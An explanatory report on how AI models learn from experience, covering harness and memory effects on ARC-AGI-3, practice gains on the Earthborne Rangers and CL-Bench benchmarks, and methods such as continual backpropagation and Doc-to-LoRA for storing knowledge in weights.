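Sometimes a model completed a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on this belief was enough to complete the level, which made Opus more confident in it. Level 2 required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus clicked on each outline instead and never recovered.

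ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 produced better ideas but couldn't settle on any. A model that kept losing its earlier reasoning would probably also fail to settle on a theory.

### OpenAI's harness experiment

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding mathematical problem and finished a Pokémon game, could hardly play simple puzzle games. The company looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory and reported the results on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

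The model reasons privately before each move. The official harness discarded this reasoning after each move, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. The model therefore couldn't see the plans or conclusions behind its earlier moves, and had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame is 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames. The human baseline for the whole of ls20 is 776 actions. By the middle of the game, the history would no longer include the early levels, which are meant to teach the rules.

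OpenAI built its own version of the harness with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other replaced truncation with compaction, which summarized the early game instead of dropping it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to restart its reasoning before each move.

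The weights were the same in both runs, so nearly two thirds of the second score depended on how the software handled memory. That score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. OpenAI's main figures combine the two settings, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### What counts as outside help

OpenAI says its models should keep their reasoning during a test because it trains and deploys them that way. ARC Prize at first defended the official setup, saying it was the same for every company. It had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding", and it had evidence that purpose-built harnesses could produce misleading scores. A team at Duke University had built one while looking at only a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87,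 but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, then granted most of what OpenAI wanted. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer could use. He admitted that allowing these settings could make comparisons between companies uneven, but thought this tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from both harnesses.

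The effect on GPT-6 Astra was even larger than on GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at different levels of reasoning effort, some of which are below:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness. More reasoning helped a lot when the model had to rely on its notes, but hardly at all otherwise. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

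Both scores depend on software that carries information from one turn to the next, so neither shows what Astra can do without a scaffold. In the Standard harness, the software carries the model's notes, and in the Provider Adapter, it carries the model's reasoning and a summary of the game. The Standard harness therefore relies more on the model selecting in advance what to write down. A person playing under the Standard rules would forget all their thoughts after each move except those they had written down. ARC Prize's human testers had no such handicap, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies and for testing whether a model can select what is worth noting.

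Both scores are weaker evidence about lasting memory than they may appear. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the notes last only for one game. A tester who came back to ls20 a week later would probably remember that the yellow stations work only once, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether a model would. A score of 100% is strong evidence that a model can learn in context over hundreds of moves, but this is persistent memory only if each turn counts as a new session.

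### Better notes and working theories

Other researchers have gone further than OpenAI in changing what a model can remember. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents that could already write notes and run code a complete log of every frame and move, which they could search with ordinary programming tools. Scores on the public games rose by 18 percentage points on average, while extra tools for taking notes added little. This is probably because a player can't tell which details will matter later. An agent trying to work out a rule on level 6 may need an exact detail from level 2 that it didn't write down.

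Zeng's team had the model write its theory of the game as a program:

1. The program predicts the next frame from the current one and a chosen action.
2. The harness replays all past moves through the program and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that would reach a goal, without spending any real moves.
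4. The harness plays those moves one at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games with each part removed in turn. Without the fourth step, its score fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. On level 2 of ls20, for instance, the agent assumed it could reuse the yellow stations and committed to 43 moves. A station disappeared on the first move, but the agent played the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy.

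Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with the full harness, compared with about 20% in the basic harness and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could keep notes and run programs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. The three scores support this, since the model's weights were the same each time. ARC Prize's objection also applies, because people who knew the public games designed the harness, and those games are easier than the hidden ones.

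GPT-6 Astra needed much less of this help. With the Standard harness, it invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game with mechanisms that stretch and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it used one short line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. When ARC Prize let it run code in the PRO-LONG harness, Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols.

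### Fewer moves than people

Before launch, ARC Prize expected that models might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. Instead, Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all-or-nothing: once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

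Astra needs half as many moves as a person in a game neither has seen. This is evidence against the general claim that language models need vastly more experience than people to learn anything new, which the comparison of 60,000 years of StarCraft with a professional's career seems to support. Astra's advantage may partly come from thinking longer, since each move lowers its score but thinking doesn't. People are paid for each game they finish in a 90-minute session, so they have good reason to try a move and see what happens instead of thinking it through.

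The models also cost much more per game than human testers. Astra's 62.7% result cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% result cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Practice on similar games

As with the earlier ARC puzzles, some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than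 Opus 4.8.

Greg Kamradt, who helped develop ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single unusual game proves little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole. He expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first, then for a broader range of puzzles as researchers add them, as happened with programming tests.

Targeted practice can't be the whole explanation. Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, two months before ARC-AGI-3 launched, yet with Zeng's harness it cleared all 183 public levels in 57% of the human baseline's actions. Three of the games had been public since a preview in July 2025, however, and developers may have trained it on other puzzle games. Astra's training data ran until April, but its official scores come from unpublished games that the designers deliberately made unlike the public ones. Astra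 may well have learned how to explore by practicing on this kind of game, but it could not have learned the rules of games it had never seen that way.

The results fit better with the claim that prediction plus RLVR, tools and scale is enough than with the claim that a new architecture is needed. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and hasn't announced a change of architecture. The results provide little evidence about next-token prediction alone. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that, as of March, models without a separate reasoning stage still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

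### Small worlds with fixed rules

When Astra came out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called ARC-AGI-3 "saturated" and told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

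Astra had more trouble with MazeBench, a larger game with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems that can take tens of thousands of moves. On the September leaderboard that Zeng's team used, Astra with tools had collected 23% of the gems available to it, while the median among the 50 best human players was 29 of 100. With Zeng's harness, Astra collected 33. In that run, it learned how ice works after about 2,600 moves and used the same rule to solve an ice maze nearly 25,000 moves later. It kept the rule through at least 35 compactions because the rule was in a program on disk.

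ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have a narrow format, definite endings and deterministic rules. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one wrong prediction is enough to show a player that its theory is wrong. At the accounting firm, a tax letter in an unexpected folder might be another exception to the filing scheme or just a mistake.

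## Tests of whether models improve with practice

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it, but it doesn't show how much better the model would play the same game on a tenth attempt. People improve at their jobs largely through repetition. The accounting firm's assistant would be far more useful if filing the first thirty-nine documents made it better at filing the fortieth.

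Rising scores alone aren't evidence that models improve with practice. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, frontier models in October 2026 were winning over 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, at the easiest setting. A few months earlier, they could barely beat it. The newer models may have been better players from their first game. To measure learning, a tester has to compare the same model with and without experience.

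### How to calculate a gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system through the same sequence of problems twice. In one run, the system keeps whatever it has accumulated. In the other, the testers wipe everything between problems. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}$$

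Suppose the firm's assistant files four documents, and a tester scores each from 0 to 1:

| Document | Memory kept | Memory wiped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent invoice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Recent tax letter | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Eleven-year-old invoice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Eleven-year-old tax letter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With its memory intact, the assistant scores lower on the last document than on the first because the documents get harder, even though experience helps it more as it goes along. Another assistant that averaged 0.8 both with and without memory would be better at filing but would have learned nothing from practice.

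To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{kept}} - \bar{r}^{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{wiped}}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 33\%$$

This normalised gain can overstate the improvement of a system that was already good. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as a 50% gain, though few users would notice it. The plain difference between the two scores favours systems that start out badly, because they have more room to improve. The team therefore also reports total reward and cost.

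A gain also means little unless the earlier problems could have helped with the later ones. In an August talk, published in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa said people often asked him why he didn't just give models the problems from an existing mathematics exam in order. He answered that exam writers make their problems independent, so even a good learner who has done problem one probably won't do much better on problem two.

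Each of the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* consists of five successive assignments in one professional role, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and passed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The main comparison is between systems that get one submission per assignment and systems that get feedback and a second try. Feedback and a second try raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Since the systems could keep their notes in both settings, that figure mostly measures the value of a corrected second attempt. It can't show how much earlier assignments helped with later ones.

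### Thirty games with no visible improvement

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning with a board game of the same name, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision shouldn't hold a model back, and it rewards both long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. The test covers the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours, and the player can score up to 21 objectives.

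In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game's opening segment up to 30 times with no visible improvement. They had the rulebook, a way to look up cards, a map and a folder for notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Epoch AI expected them to beat many beginners on a first playthrough. They also outscored models from a year earlier, but this was because they started with higher scores, and they didn't learn any faster.

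Their main tactical weakness was a mechanic called fatigue. When something tires the player, cards move from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supplies all at once. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula for a deck of 24 cards, if the player also draws one card per round and loses $f$ cards to fatigue:

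$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They tended to pursue objectives before dealing with the animals and obstacles that caused fatigue. Fatigue is a useful second measure of learning because a player could get better at managing it before completing more objectives, but the models showed no such improvement.

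They also explored very little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck. Most playthroughs were free for experiments, so a sensible player would try many types. Depending on the model, a single type accounted for between half and all of the exploratory playthroughs. Newer models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

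The models might have had nothing useful to write down because they explored poorly. Epoch AI checked this by giving them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, and the scores stayed far below the expert's 20, which suggests the models also had trouble using good notes. Byrnes's distinction between information and understanding would predict something like this, but the researchers later wrote a fuller guide with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, and it helped more. The models seem to have been better at following a procedure than at turning general advice into one.

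The July result was preliminary because Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times and the scores were noisy. A few informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex brought no significant improvement, but the researchers acknowledged that another setup might.

In August, Epoch AI tested whether scores depended on when the harness condensed a model's history, a step called compaction. It compared compaction after 250,000 tokens with compaction close to the limit of each model's context window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The timing of compaction therefore made about as much difference to these two models as the first strategy guide had.

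### Human players and a better comparison

Epoch AI initially compared the models with one experienced player's recent near-perfect game. From mid-July to mid-August, it recruited 15 people from the researchers' personal and professional networks, two of whom dropped out early. Some already knew the game. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for scoring 10 objectives and another 25% for scoring 15. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version. Each person had up to ten playthroughs but could finish early, and only the last two counted. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

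Epoch AI also introduced a gain score, which is a model's best result from the last two of ten playthroughs minus its best result from a separate run of only two, in which the model has to score as high as it can immediately. If the long run ended with 9 and 11 objectives and the short one gave 7 and 8, the gain would be three. This method probably understates learning a little, because the first game of the short run may help with the second.

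People can't be made to forget a game and start again, so Epoch AI measured their gains by subtracting the best of their first two playthroughs from the best of their final two. This may overstate their learning, because they knew the first games wouldn't count and could have used them to explore. Epoch AI read the transcripts and found no one who had played those games without trying to do well. Human and machine gains still weren't measured in exactly the same way, and the 13 people tested were a small and unusual sample because they were acquaintances of the researchers.

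### Astra's card and the October results

GPT-6 Astra was the first model in Epoch AI's tests to score above the median human on average, and it occasionally matched the best human's score. It completed every objective in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential. The best human player had also used it.

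Epoch AI banned the card in September. It accepted that the strategy was legitimate but wanted to measure more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Several other frontier models scored about the same with and without the card, so Epoch AI thinks older scores remain comparable.

The ban has a drawback, since noticing what a neglected card can do is something we hope models learn from practice. But once a player has found the trick, the test has little left to measure. Astra's perfect scores also don't show whether it found the trick through practice or would have spotted it in its first game; only a comparison with a short run could show that.

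By October, models had begun to do better in those comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained two to three. In July, the gains had been negative or indistinguishable from zero. Five objectives is nearly a quarter of the maximum score, but Opus 5.5 gained that many in only one experimental setting. Epoch AI had also cut the number of runs in its larger experiments from ten to five.

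The trend seems to have continued with newer models. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, unless the improvement was confined to the one setting. If Ou's comparison with people relies on the two measures above, the models may be even closer to human learners than the title suggests, because the human figure is more likely to be too high than the models' figure.

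### The audit

Epoch AI had also paid an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to review the first version of the test. The auditors called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark. They were less positive about it as a test of continual learning. They thought it "may measure" that ability while "under-eliciting" what the models could do.

They mainly argued that a model could carry a lesson forward only through its notes or the summaries made at compaction, and they suggested switching each off to see what it contributed. Epoch AI agreed with the argument, but models compact several times in a single playthrough, so they could hardly play without either. The substitute test, which compares ten playthroughs with two, shows how much a model gains from more experience but can't separate the contribution of notes from that of compaction.

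The auditors also found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. They proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined both because it considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It found the case for a common compaction method compelling, but kept each company's own because customers would normally use that.

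Epoch AI conceded that its test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. That limitation is reasonable in a test of what models do without special help, and it makes the October gains more impressive. But it means the July result was good evidence only that the models didn't learn with this much support, not that they couldn't learn. The same problem arose with ARC-AGI-3, where a change of harness tripled a model's score.

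### Hidden patterns in six kinds of work

A single board game might suit some models and not others. CL-Bench, a benchmark from Asawa and colleagues, instead has 301 problems in six sequences: software issues, radio signals, patient survival, database questions, sales forecasts and poker. Each sequence has a pattern that the model isn't told about, such as an opponent's habits or the layout of a codebase. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

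In the database task, the model answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns unhelpful names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified. They stored the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Its reward for a correct answer is the share of those queries it doesn't use, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. The model is told that a migration has happened, but must work out which of the things it learned earlier still apply.

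Success on the radio task depends more directly on memory. The model has to map all the transmitters in a band, including those that are currently silent. If it detected a transmitter in scans two and five, it should still list that transmitter in scan seven. A system that retains nothing between scans can't do this, even if it is otherwise capable.

The team tried several ways for a system to keep what it had learned. The simplest was plain in-context learning, which leaves the whole conversation in the context window. With a notepad, the model rewrites a set of notes at every step. A system called Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and another called ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex hold one long conversation and compact it when necessary. These are the normalised gains for the two models that the team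 tested most widely, with later figures from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*:

| Method | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
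| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Plain in-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. The evidence supports this well for both ACE and the notepad. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain in-context learning with the same model and gained less than half as much. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad's normalised reward was only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% for plain in-context learning.

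The evidence against Mem0 is weak. With GPT-5.4, it matched plain in-context learning's gain in the paper and exceeds it on the leaderboard. Its reward was lower (15.1% against 20.1%), but with uncertainties of 6.4 and 9.1 points, the difference could easily be chance. Claude Code now ties with plain in-context learning for the highest gain. A safer conclusion is that extra memory systems often didn't help and sometimes did harm.

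The sequences were also short enough for the plain method to work well. The longest has 120 problems, while an employee may handle thousands. Asawa said he didn't know whether in-context learning would get worse over hundreds or thousands of problems. A system that keeps everything in one conversation is like the accounting firm's assistant on Monday afternoon, while its session is still open.

Learning differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. The top-ranked system learned most clearly on sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all on poker, software and the patient studies. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible gain on the sales task and 43.6% on the database task.

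Some of the failures look basic. In the sales task, one model forecast too many bed frames for New York, then cut its forecast. After feedback showed that the new forecast was too low, the model returned to the first one instead of choosing a number in between, and was wrong again. In the patient studies, a model dismissed relevant information because it attributed the definitions to "a different study schema" that didn't exist.

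### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Researchers use "plasticity" for the ability to take in new information and "stability" for the ability to retain useful old information. The two can conflict. For example, an assistant that rewrites its notes after every surprise will adapt quickly when the firm changes its filing scheme, but it may also abandon a correct rule because of one misfiled letter.

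CL-Bench separates stability from plasticity by measuring gains after a task changes, such as after a database migration. A gain on the first problem after the change must come from earlier lessons, since the system hasn't had any feedback on the new version, so it counts as stability. Gains on the problems that follow count as plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, though it adapted less well to new information. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code were the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with plain in-context learning had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task.

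*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether agents can remember earlier work and combine it, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). At the accounting firm, a tester might first give the assistant a tax letter, then an eleven-year-old invoice, and then an eleven-year-old tax letter. The third document requires both earlier lessons, so a failure there may mean that the assistant didn't remember or combine them. If the tester drew three documents at random, they might be unrelated, and an assistant with an excellent memory would then score the same as one with none.

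Shu and colleagues found much the same with real agents. Ordinary sequences barely distinguished the memory designs, while controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs could take in new lessons. This supports Asawa's objection to stringing exam problems together.

The controlled sequences could also make a memory system look better than it is, because they were designed so that earlier work would be useful. Shu and colleagues therefore also tested agents on ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from training sequences. Gains on these were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A memory that helps with related tasks can distract the agent on unrelated ones, and outside a test nobody tells the agent which tasks are related. Shu and colleagues also built a system called MemProbe, which filters out unreliable experiences and stores past interactions, insights and skills.

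*ContinualSkillBench* suggests something similar for longer sequences. It has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, arranged so that skills from one subtask can help with another. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely across models and fields.

### How fast the ability is changing

Only EBR-bench has measured improvement with practice across successive generations of models. In about three months, models went from no detectable learning to gains of two to five objectives. CL-Bench's leaderboard still lists only the twelve systems from its paper, and the newest model among them is Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The low scores on CL-Bench therefore can't show whether later models learn better.

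Some of the change on EBR-bench may come from the test itself, because Epoch AI revised its method three times between July and September. In August, for example, it told the models more clearly that they had to discover the objectives themselves, which may have encouraged them to explore. But a gain compares two runs of the same model under the same rules, so revisions distort it less than they distort a raw score. Epoch AI also saw more capable models take better notes, which is a plausible cause of the larger gains.

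Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. Epoch AI thought in July that such training could raise scores and that companies probably hadn't made it a priority. Amodei and Patel would disagree about whether such training carries over to other kinds of work. Running the newest models on CL-Bench would help settle this and would be cheap, since one pass through all six tasks cost $8 to $63 with the earlier models.

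The gains so far come from models with fixed weights, which learn through notes and context. CL-Bench does not yet include any method that updates the weights. No one knows how long the improvement would continue, either. A person can need dozens of playthroughs to master Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough trials in September because the extra games had made little difference, but most of the models in those trials had learned almost nothing from the first ten playthroughs.

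## Experiments that store new knowledge in a model's weights

For decades, researchers have tried to build networks that keep learning after their main training. If such a method worked well on a large language model, the accounting firm's assistant could learn the filing scheme on Monday and apply it on Friday without relying on a note that it might miss or misread. Several methods published since 2024 partly achieve this, but researchers have demonstrated them only on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

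### Why developers freeze the weights

The best-known reason is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen in a network with only three weights. Suppose the network's answer to task A is $a + s$, which should equal 2, and its answer to task B is $s + b$, which should equal −1. The tasks share the weight $s$, and all three weights start at zero. Gradient descent on task A reduces the squared error $(a+s-2)^2$. Since $a$ and $s$ affect this error equally, they move by equal amounts.

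| Training | $a$ | $s$ | $b$ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A, B, A, B | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.75 | −1 |
| A, then B with $a$ and $s$ frozen | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

Training on B moved $s$ from 1 to 0, which made the answer to A wrong. The network could have fit both tasks (with $a=2$, $s=0$ and $b=-1$, for example), but the error on B has no term for A, so nothing kept $s$ in place. The last two rows show two common remedies. Replay, which means training again on old material, cuts the remaining error on A from 1 to 0.25. Freezing the old weights and giving the new task its own weight avoids the error, but the network needs more weights for every new task.

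Language models also forget, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence. In one study it covers, models of 1 to 7 billion parameters lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on, and the larger models lost more. Another found that models sometimes still have the knowledge they seem to have lost but no longer apply it properly to the old task. Freezing the bottom layers largely prevents this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, also tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere.

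Forgetting can affect safety as well as knowledge. In tests on a benchmark called TRACE, training on new tasks eroded models' safety alignment. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said in early 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to the publication Transformer. Freezing a model's weights also stops malicious users from retraining it through conversation.

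Cost is another obstacle. The most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). For a large language model, that may cost millions of dollars each time.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare's team, which includes Rich Sutton, studied another problem, which is that a network can lose its ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers earlier ones. They gave an image-recognition network thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early ones, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some settings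 it did worse.

In related experiments, the researchers found that many of the network's units had stopped responding to almost any input, while others had become near-copies of one another. Gradient descent starts from varied random weights, and long training gradually uses up the variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some of it back:

1. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm updates a running score for how much each unit contributes to the next layer: $u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$, where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights.
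2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers at first.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of steps, since its score also starts at zero.

Continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512, but this was enough to prevent the decline on the image tasks. In another test, which added image classes five at a time, the standard network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With the standard algorithm, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed until it failed every episode. It kept improving for all 50 million steps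 when trained with continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that sustained learning needs a random component, but their own results don't fully support this. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough on its own to keep the image network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Their method also doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting. In the experiment with added classes, for instance, the network kept training on the old classes as new ones were added. A language model would need both the ability to keep learning and some protection against forgetting.

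### Small sets of extra weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix $W$ contains 16 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, $B$ is 4,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,000, so together they contain only 64,000. Removing $B$ and $A$ restores the original model exactly. Companies already let customers adapt models this way, but each adaptation usually requires its own data and training run.

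Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wanted to skip that run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, start from an existing technique called context distillation. A model answers questions about a document that is in its context, and a second copy, which can't see the document, trains to give the same answers. For a document $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the training minimises

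$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This measures how far the second copy's probabilities are from the first's, so the second copy learns the answer the first copy gave and which other answers were plausible.

Distillation requires a new round of training for every document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a separate network of 309 million parameters once, on about 3.2 million passages. That network takes any new document as input and directly outputs the matrices $A$ and $B$. With Gemma-2-2B, this took under a second per document. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the model then scored 82.5% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt.

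Doc-to-LoRA's results on longer documents were uneven. On one test, it took 0.2 seconds and reached 86% of the score the model gets with the document in context, while ordinary distillation with 25 practice questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75%. On two other tests, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half the in-context score. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that distillation with hundreds or thousands of practice questions would probably beat their method, though much more slowly.

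The more serious problem is interference. When the researchers turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into extra weights, the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. The researchers suspect that their network learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this.

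For the accounting firm, Doc-to-LoRA could turn Monday's explanation into a small file that Friday's session loads. The harness would still have to detect when the file is needed, as it would with a note. Until someone fixes the interference, loading the file might also make the assistant worse at tasks other than filing.

### Training while reading

In most forms of test-time training, some of the weights change as the model works through a text. Older versions needed special layers, so developers had to train a model from scratch to use them. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid this by reusing weights that every transformer already has. These are the final matrices of some of its feedforward blocks, the layers that process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. The model reads in chunks of about 512 to 1,024 tokens:

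1. It processes a chunk with the matrix $W$ as it stands.
2. It then updates the matrix for the next chunk: $W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\hat{V}^{\top}Z$.

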